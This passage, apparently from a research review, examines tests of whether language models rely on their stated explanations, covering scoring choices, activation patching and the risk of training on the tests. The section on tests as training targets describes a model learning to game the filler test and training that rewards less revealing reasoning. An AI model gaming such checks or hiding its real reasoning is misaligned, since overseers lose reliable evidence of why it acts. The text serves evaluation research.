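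The tests' results also depend on how they are scored. In a draft from February 2025, Zaman and Srivastava counted ties as failures and concluded that all the tests often did no better than chance. The filler test scored 28.0 percent on fact-checking with Gemma in that draft, compared with 89.3 percent in the published version. The new rule for ties cannot explain the whole difference, because even if every failed pair in the draft had been a tie, the score would have risen only to 64 percent. The published paper adds that the results depend heavily on whether a test counts only drops in the answer's score or changes in either direction.

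*Towards Faithful Natural Language Explanations* (2025) uses activation patching, which means replacing some of the model's internal states and observing the effect, to measure whether the explanation and the answer have consistent causes inside the model. This avoids the unnatural inputs that filler and truncated sentences create, and it comes closer to testing the stated reasons. But if a model computes its answer first and then writes a justification, that early result influences both the explanation and the final answer. The two could then have consistent causes even though the explanation gives the wrong reasons.

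### When a test becomes the training target

A test provides evidence of reliance if models that do not rely on their explanations usually fail it. Training a model to pass the test can teach it to pass without relying on its explanation. Suppose a model gives its answer a probability of 0.90 after its reasoning and 0.85 when filler replaces the reasoning, so it scores 0.05 on the filler test. Training could teach it to lower its confidence to, say, 0.10 whenever it sees filler. Its score would rise to 0.80, but its behaviour with intact reasoning would stay the same. Hsia and colleagues did much the same by using a detector for texts whose explanation had been removed.

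Training a model on a test can also have real benefits, but the test is then weak evidence of them. For example, two of the four evaluations of CASE use alterations that closely resemble those in its training. Evaluations that use kinds of alteration absent from training, like those in LIFT, are more informative, at least until researchers start choosing training methods based on those results too.

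A flawed test does more damage as a reward than as a measurement. On multi-step questions with Qwen, the filler test scored the unfaithful explanation higher in nearly a third of pairs. Preference training that used this test to choose between explanations would reinforce the wrong one about as often. Random errors would mostly slow the training down, but consistent errors would teach the model whatever the test wrongly rewards. Jia and colleagues' divergence metric for necessity, which ranked the less open of two models higher, could steer training towards reasoning that discloses less. The filler test would reward any text that makes the answer more probable, and when the answer is "positive", that word alone would do so better than most texts.
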